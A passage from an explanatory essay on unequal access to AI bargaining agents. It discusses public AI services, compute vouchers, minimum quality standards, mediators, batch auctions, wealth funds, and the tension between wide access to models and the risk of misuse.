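256 × 10,000 × 86,400 / (4 × 500 × 6) ≈ 18.4 million people a day.

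On the same assumptions, 512 chips could serve about 37 million of the country's 52 million people. But agents use far more tokens than chatbots. If each user's agent generated 20,000 tokens a day, as in the earlier example of a single negotiation, the chips could serve only 3.7 million people. The operators may have to choose between making the service capable and allowing unlimited use.

At least half of the models in the service must be Korean, and operators must give at least 30 percent of usage to Korean models from other companies. This reduces dependence on any one supplier but may exclude better foreign models. The science minister says the technology will be almost 90 percent as good as some foreign companies' paid services. President Lee Jae-myung has also suggested paying users a "data dividend" for records of how they use AI. That could hurt the people the service is meant to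 help, because those records may reveal how much they would pay for things.

### Vouchers, public computing and permission

Frazier wants the United States to subsidise private services through a "Token Floor". The Treasury would buy tokens in bulk, and every American would get a monthly allocation to spend on any certified model. Congress could pay for it with a levy on large AI developers' revenue or with money from the fund that subsidises broadband. At list prices, an allowance of $17 a month for 100 million people would cost $20.4 billion a year.

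Letting people switch providers makes lock-in less likely. Frazier criticises "Universal Basic Compute", OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's idea of giving every citizen a share of the use of a future OpenAI model, because it would leave one company in control. Vouchers pay for tokens, but they don't give people the judgement to use them well, which seems to have determined who gained from AI advice in the Kenyan experiment. If computing power is scarce, vouchers could also raise its price, so that part of the subsidy goes to the providers.

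OpenAI's policy proposals include a "Right to AI". Tech Policy Press' *OpenAI's New Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age is a Policymercial* compares this to CalCompute, a public computing cluster for startups, researchers and community groups. SB 1047, a California bill that OpenAI opposed, would have created the cluster. The governor vetoed the bill in 2024, but a 2025 law, SB 53, revived the plan. Raw computing power mostly helps organisations that can build their own systems, so it would do little for a tenant.

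Even an AI agent that is good and free is of limited use if websites block it. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* proposes that anyone entitled to use an online service should normally be allowed to use it through an agent. Platforms could restrict agents only to prevent concrete harm, and only by the least restrictive means. American law may be moving the other way. A preliminary ruling in Amazon's lawsuit against the AI company Perplexity suggests that an agent needs the platform's permission as well as the user's. A right to use agents would strengthen customers' position against platforms, but customers with good agents would benefit most.

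### How high the minimum must be

A fixed minimum is enough for finding an unfair clause in a lease, but in a contest it loses value as rivals' agents improve.

Suppose the weaker company in the licence contest uses a free public agent that starts out half as effective as its rival's, and the best private agents double in effectiveness every year. If the rival's agent is *a* times as effective as the public one, the weaker company nets 100 / (1 + *a*)² and the two companies spend a total of 200*a* / (1 + *a*)². The table compares a public agent that never improves with one that the government keeps half as effective as the best private agents.

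| Years since launch | Fixed minimum: weaker company nets | Fixed minimum: both spend | Rising minimum: weaker company nets | Rising minimum: both spend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11.1 | 44.4 | 11.1 | 44.4 |
| 1 | 4.0 | 32.0 | 11.1 | 44.4 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 19.8 | 11.1 | 44.4 |

After two years, the rising minimum leaves the weaker company about nine times better off than the fixed minimum does. It also keeps the contest close, so the companies spend more than twice as much trying to win. Total welfare is 55.6 instead of 80.2, even before subtracting the cost of the programme. This conflict between helping the weaker side and raising total welfare doesn't arise when two sides only divide a surplus. A government might therefore put more money into agents for rent and wage negotiations than into agents for litigation.

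If "90 percent as good" meant 90 percent as effective in a contest, a Korean company using the public service would net 22.4, close to the 25 it would get with equal AI. If the best agents then doubled in effectiveness and the public service did not improve, the company would net less than 10. A guarantee should therefore specify how far the public service may fall behind the best agent, instead of naming a particular model. The best open-weight models are three or four months behind on general ability, so a government could promise a lag of no more than six months without depending on any one company.

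### Disclosure and pairing

Other proposals would leave agents unequal but try to limit what the better ones can win. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* proposes requiring agents to disclose their purpose and whom they act for. The European Union's AI Act already requires companies to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system, unless that is obvious. A New York law from 2025 requires sellers to say when an algorithm has used a customer's personal data to set a price. Neither law requires companies to disclose how good their agents are.

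Disclosing which model an agent uses might help people like the Project Deal participants, who didn't seem to notice that a weaker agent was getting them worse deals. But a model's general ability is a poor guide to how well it bargains, and a seller's agent could demand more if it learned that its opponent was weak. Requiring only businesses to disclose would reduce that risk. Sharp and colleagues suggest measuring how free and premium agents perform against each other, which would give customers more information than a model's name.

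A marketplace could also pair agents of similar strength, much as chess tournaments pair players by rating. This would only work with many interchangeable buyers and sellers. A tenant who wants a particular flat, for example, has to deal with its landlord's agent. Pairing also reduces choice. In the earlier example of price quotes, a buyer who can approach only four of nine sellers expects a lowest price of 68 instead of 64. That difference is the same amount the seller's better agent won in the machine sale.

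Tullock's contest model implies that pairing equally strong contestants would increase spending. The evidence for this is mixed. *Tournaments, Contestant Heterogeneity and Performance* (2024) finds that weaker contestants try less hard against stronger ones, but that stronger contestants don't behave as the model predicts. Some organisers want more effort, and Fan, Kuang and Lu (2026) show in *Generalized Multidimensional Contests with Asymmetric Players* that the rule producing the most effort can give the weaker side a head start. A company that sells tokens to both sides would also profit from a close contest.

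### Mediators

Choosing an agent is a strategic decision because the best choice depends on what the other side uses. Madmon and Tennenholtz (2025) argue in *Position* that a mediator, such as an online platform, should influence these choices so that people gain more in total. In their main example, two parties bargain over a contract. Each can use an expensive model or a cheap one, and the second party can add a tool that looks up market prices. The tool costs money. It makes the deal more efficient but also gives the second party a larger share.

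| Agents used | First party gains | Second party gains | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expensive models, no tool | 3.91 | 4.23 | 8.14 |
| Cheap models, with the tool | 3.90 | 3.90 | 7.80 |
| Cheap models, no tool | 4.62 | 3.85 | 8.47 |

Without a mediator, both parties choose the cheap model and the second adds the tool, which gives the lowest total in the table. If the platform bans the tool, both still choose cheap models and the total rises to 8.47, but the second party is 0.05 worse off and only the first gains. If the second party were a tenant, a mediator that aimed only to raise the total would take away the tenant's best source of information. Madmon and Tennenholtz suggest that a mediator could be required to leave nobody worse off. The first party could meet that requirement here by paying the second a little over 0.05.

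A mediator can also use payments. Suppose two parties each lose 2 unless their AI agents communicate in the same format. Free-form language gives 5 to the party with a powerful proprietary model and 3 to the one with a cheaper open model, while a structured format reverses those gains. The mediator promises the first party a bonus of 6 if it uses free-form language and the second doesn't. Free-form language is then the first party's best choice whatever the second does, so the second chooses it too, and the mediator never has to pay. The total gain is 8, of which the better-equipped party gets 5. If the mediator instead tossed a coin and told both which format to use, the total would still be 8, but each would get 4 on average.

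Experiments suggest that such arrangements can work between AI agents. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on four games with the same temptation to cheat as in the warehouse example. In one version, the agents could hand their decisions to a mediator whose plan everyone knew. In another, they could agree to binding contracts that set payments based on what each agent did. The agents proposed the plans and contracts themselves and voted on them.

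For the two firms sharing a warehouse, a suitable mediator would keep to the agreement if both firms handed over their decisions. If only one did, the mediator would cheat on its behalf. A firm that hands over its decision gains 30 if the other does too, whereas cheating would earn it 10. If the other firm doesn't, the first does as well as it would by cheating.

The table gives the average gains on a scale where 0 percent means that everyone cheats and 100 percent that everyone cooperates.

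| Arrangement | All six models | Best model | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 14% | −13% |
| Repeated games with the same partner | 59% | 65% | 50% |
| Mediator | 70% | 87% | 24% |
| Contract | 80% | 114% | 45% |

A model can score more than 100 percent under a contract because other players may pay it. Gemini 3 Flash with reasoning turned off, one of the cheaper models in the test, performed best with contracts. GPT-4o, an old model, did worst under every arrangement in the table. Mediators may therefore help people with cheap agents, but they don't remove the need for a minimum standard.

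Madmon and Tennenholtz accept that some markets correct themselves and that a badly designed intervention can do harm. They want mediators only where there is a clear reason for one, such as unequal information or power. A mediator needs control over tools or prices, so it would often be a platform with its own interests. If competing shops let a mediator set their prices to maximise their joint gains, it would be running a cartel.

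### Batch auctions

Organisers can make some contests less wasteful by changing what wins. Budish and colleagues propose that stock exchanges end the races for speed by holding frequent batch auctions, for instance every tenth of a second, instead of handling orders one at a time.

Suppose a dealer is offering 1,000 shares of a fund at 100.00 when news arrives that makes them worth 100.10. On an ordinary exchange, the first trader to respond buys them all and gains 100, while a rival who arrives a moment later gets nothing. A batch auction works as follows:

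1. The exchange collects orders for a tenth of a second without showing them to anyone or carrying them out.

2. The dealer can use this time to cancel the old offer or raise its price, and other traders can send in bids.

3. At the end of the interval, the exchange looks for a single price that balances supply and demand. If the old offer is still there and three traders have each bid 100.10 for 1,000 shares, the price is 100.10.

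4. All trades take place at that price. The traders want more shares than the dealer is selling, so each gets a third of them. Nobody makes a profit at the dealer's expense, and the order in which the bids arrived makes no difference.

A trader who bid only 100.05, hoping to keep half the gain, would get no shares because the others bid more. The traders now compete on price instead of speed, and dealers no longer have to charge all their customers extra to cover the money they lost in speed races.

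A lead of 5 millionths of a second matters only if news arrives so late in the interval that the faster trader can respond in time and the slower one can't. For an interval of 100,000 millionths of a second, the chance of this is

5 / 100,000 = 1 in 20,000.

Cboe Europe and Deutsche Börse already run similar auctions alongside continuous trading, according to *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026). *Comparing Market Mechanism Efficiencies* (2026) reports that batch auctions gained market share rapidly after new EU trading rules took effect in 2018. The EU's markets regulator found that continuous trading on public order books declined between 2022 and 2025, partly because more trading moved to such auctions. Traders can still race on the continuous markets, however. The American exchange IEX instead delays all incoming orders by 350 millionths of a second.

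Batch auctions also have drawbacks. Traders must wait and can't be sure their orders will go through. Prices go stale if the interval between auctions is too long, and a very short interval brings back some of the racing. Existing exchanges have little reason to switch because they make money by selling fast connections, a point *How Much Screening Buys a Second?* (2026) takes from other work by Budish and colleagues.

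The auctions also do nothing about larger advantages, so a fund whose AI understands a company's results a day before other investors do would still profit. But the same principle could apply outside finance. An agent that checks listings every minute has a large advantage if a landlord gives a flat to the first suitable applicant, but much less of one if the landlord considers every application that arrives by Friday.

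### Taxes and shared ownership

Taxes on capital would limit how far the gains from unequal access compound, though they wouldn't change the access itself. Governments wouldn't need to know who used which AI. But a tax that takes the same percentage of every fortune doesn't change how rich one investor is relative to another. Under a progressive tax like the one Trammell and Patel propose, an investor who earns 3 percentage points a year more than a poorer rival might pay 2 points more in tax. The remaining 1-point lead would multiply the investor's wealth relative to the rival's by 1.35 over 30 years, instead of 2.46.

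Governments could also give everyone a share of the capital. OpenAI has proposed a national wealth fund that AI companies would help to finance, along with taxes on automated labour, as The Next Web (2026) reported. The fund would invest in AI companies and in businesses that use AI, and could pay the returns directly to citizens. OpenAI doesn't specify how to finance it. But Altman has elsewhere suggested that companies above a certain value should hand over shares worth 2.5 percent of their market value each year, according to Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A 'Social Contract' For The Intelligence Age*. If the fund kept all these shares, after ten years it would own

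1 − 0.975^10 ≈ 22 percent

of those companies.

If a fund owned 20 percent of all American public stocks on behalf of everyone equally, the poorest half of households would own 10.8 percent of stocks, up from 1 percent on the 2023 figures. The share owned by the richest 1 percent would fall from 54 percent to 43.4 percent. Both results count households' shares of the fund. A tenant would still face a landlord with a better AI agent, but would also own part of the companies that profit from AI. The levy that finances the fund could fail if companies moved abroad or stayed just below the threshold, and a later government could spend the fund.

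A 2025 American law already spreads ownership on a small scale. It creates investment accounts for children, with $1,000 from the government for each child born from 2025 to 2028. At a return of 5 percent, the $1,000 would grow to about $2,400 in 18 years. Families can add up to $5,000 a year, and adding the full amount every year would bring the total to about $143,000. The accounts could therefore also widen the gap between children whose parents can save and those whose parents can't.

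### Wide access and misuse

Developers could shorten the lag between the best-equipped users and everyone else by releasing models sooner or publishing their weights, and governments could help other countries get access. In *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025) distinguish between sharing the resources for developing AI, access to finished systems, and the money that AI earns.

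The case for wide access is strongest for poor countries. Nearly 700 million people live in extreme poverty, and many lack the computers and reliable internet that AI requires. Dennis and colleagues note that markets may spread AI quickly without help, but that rich countries could benefit sooner and more. Restrictions can also give an advantage to whoever is exempt from them. Sharp and colleagues expect that some governments may allow exports of only weaker versions of agents.

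The case for restriction is that wider access could also give criminals or hostile states dangerous capabilities. Sharing the means to develop AI could intensify competition between developers and make them less careful about safety. A company can withdraw a hosted model that turns out to be dangerous, but it can't recall weights that people have already downloaded.

The two aims conflict less if developers can restrict dangerous capabilities separately, as Anthropic does by giving Fable stronger safeguards than Mythos. Good and bad uses of persuasion are harder to separate, because an agent that can persuade a landlord to lower the rent may also be able to persuade a pensioner to hand over their savings.

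Depending on another country's AI has risks as well. Lee justified South Korea's public service partly by the need to protect national data, citing a breach that involved Mythos. Sharing money instead of models avoids the risk of misuse, but a country that receives only money still has to use weaker agents to negotiate its trade and loan agreements.
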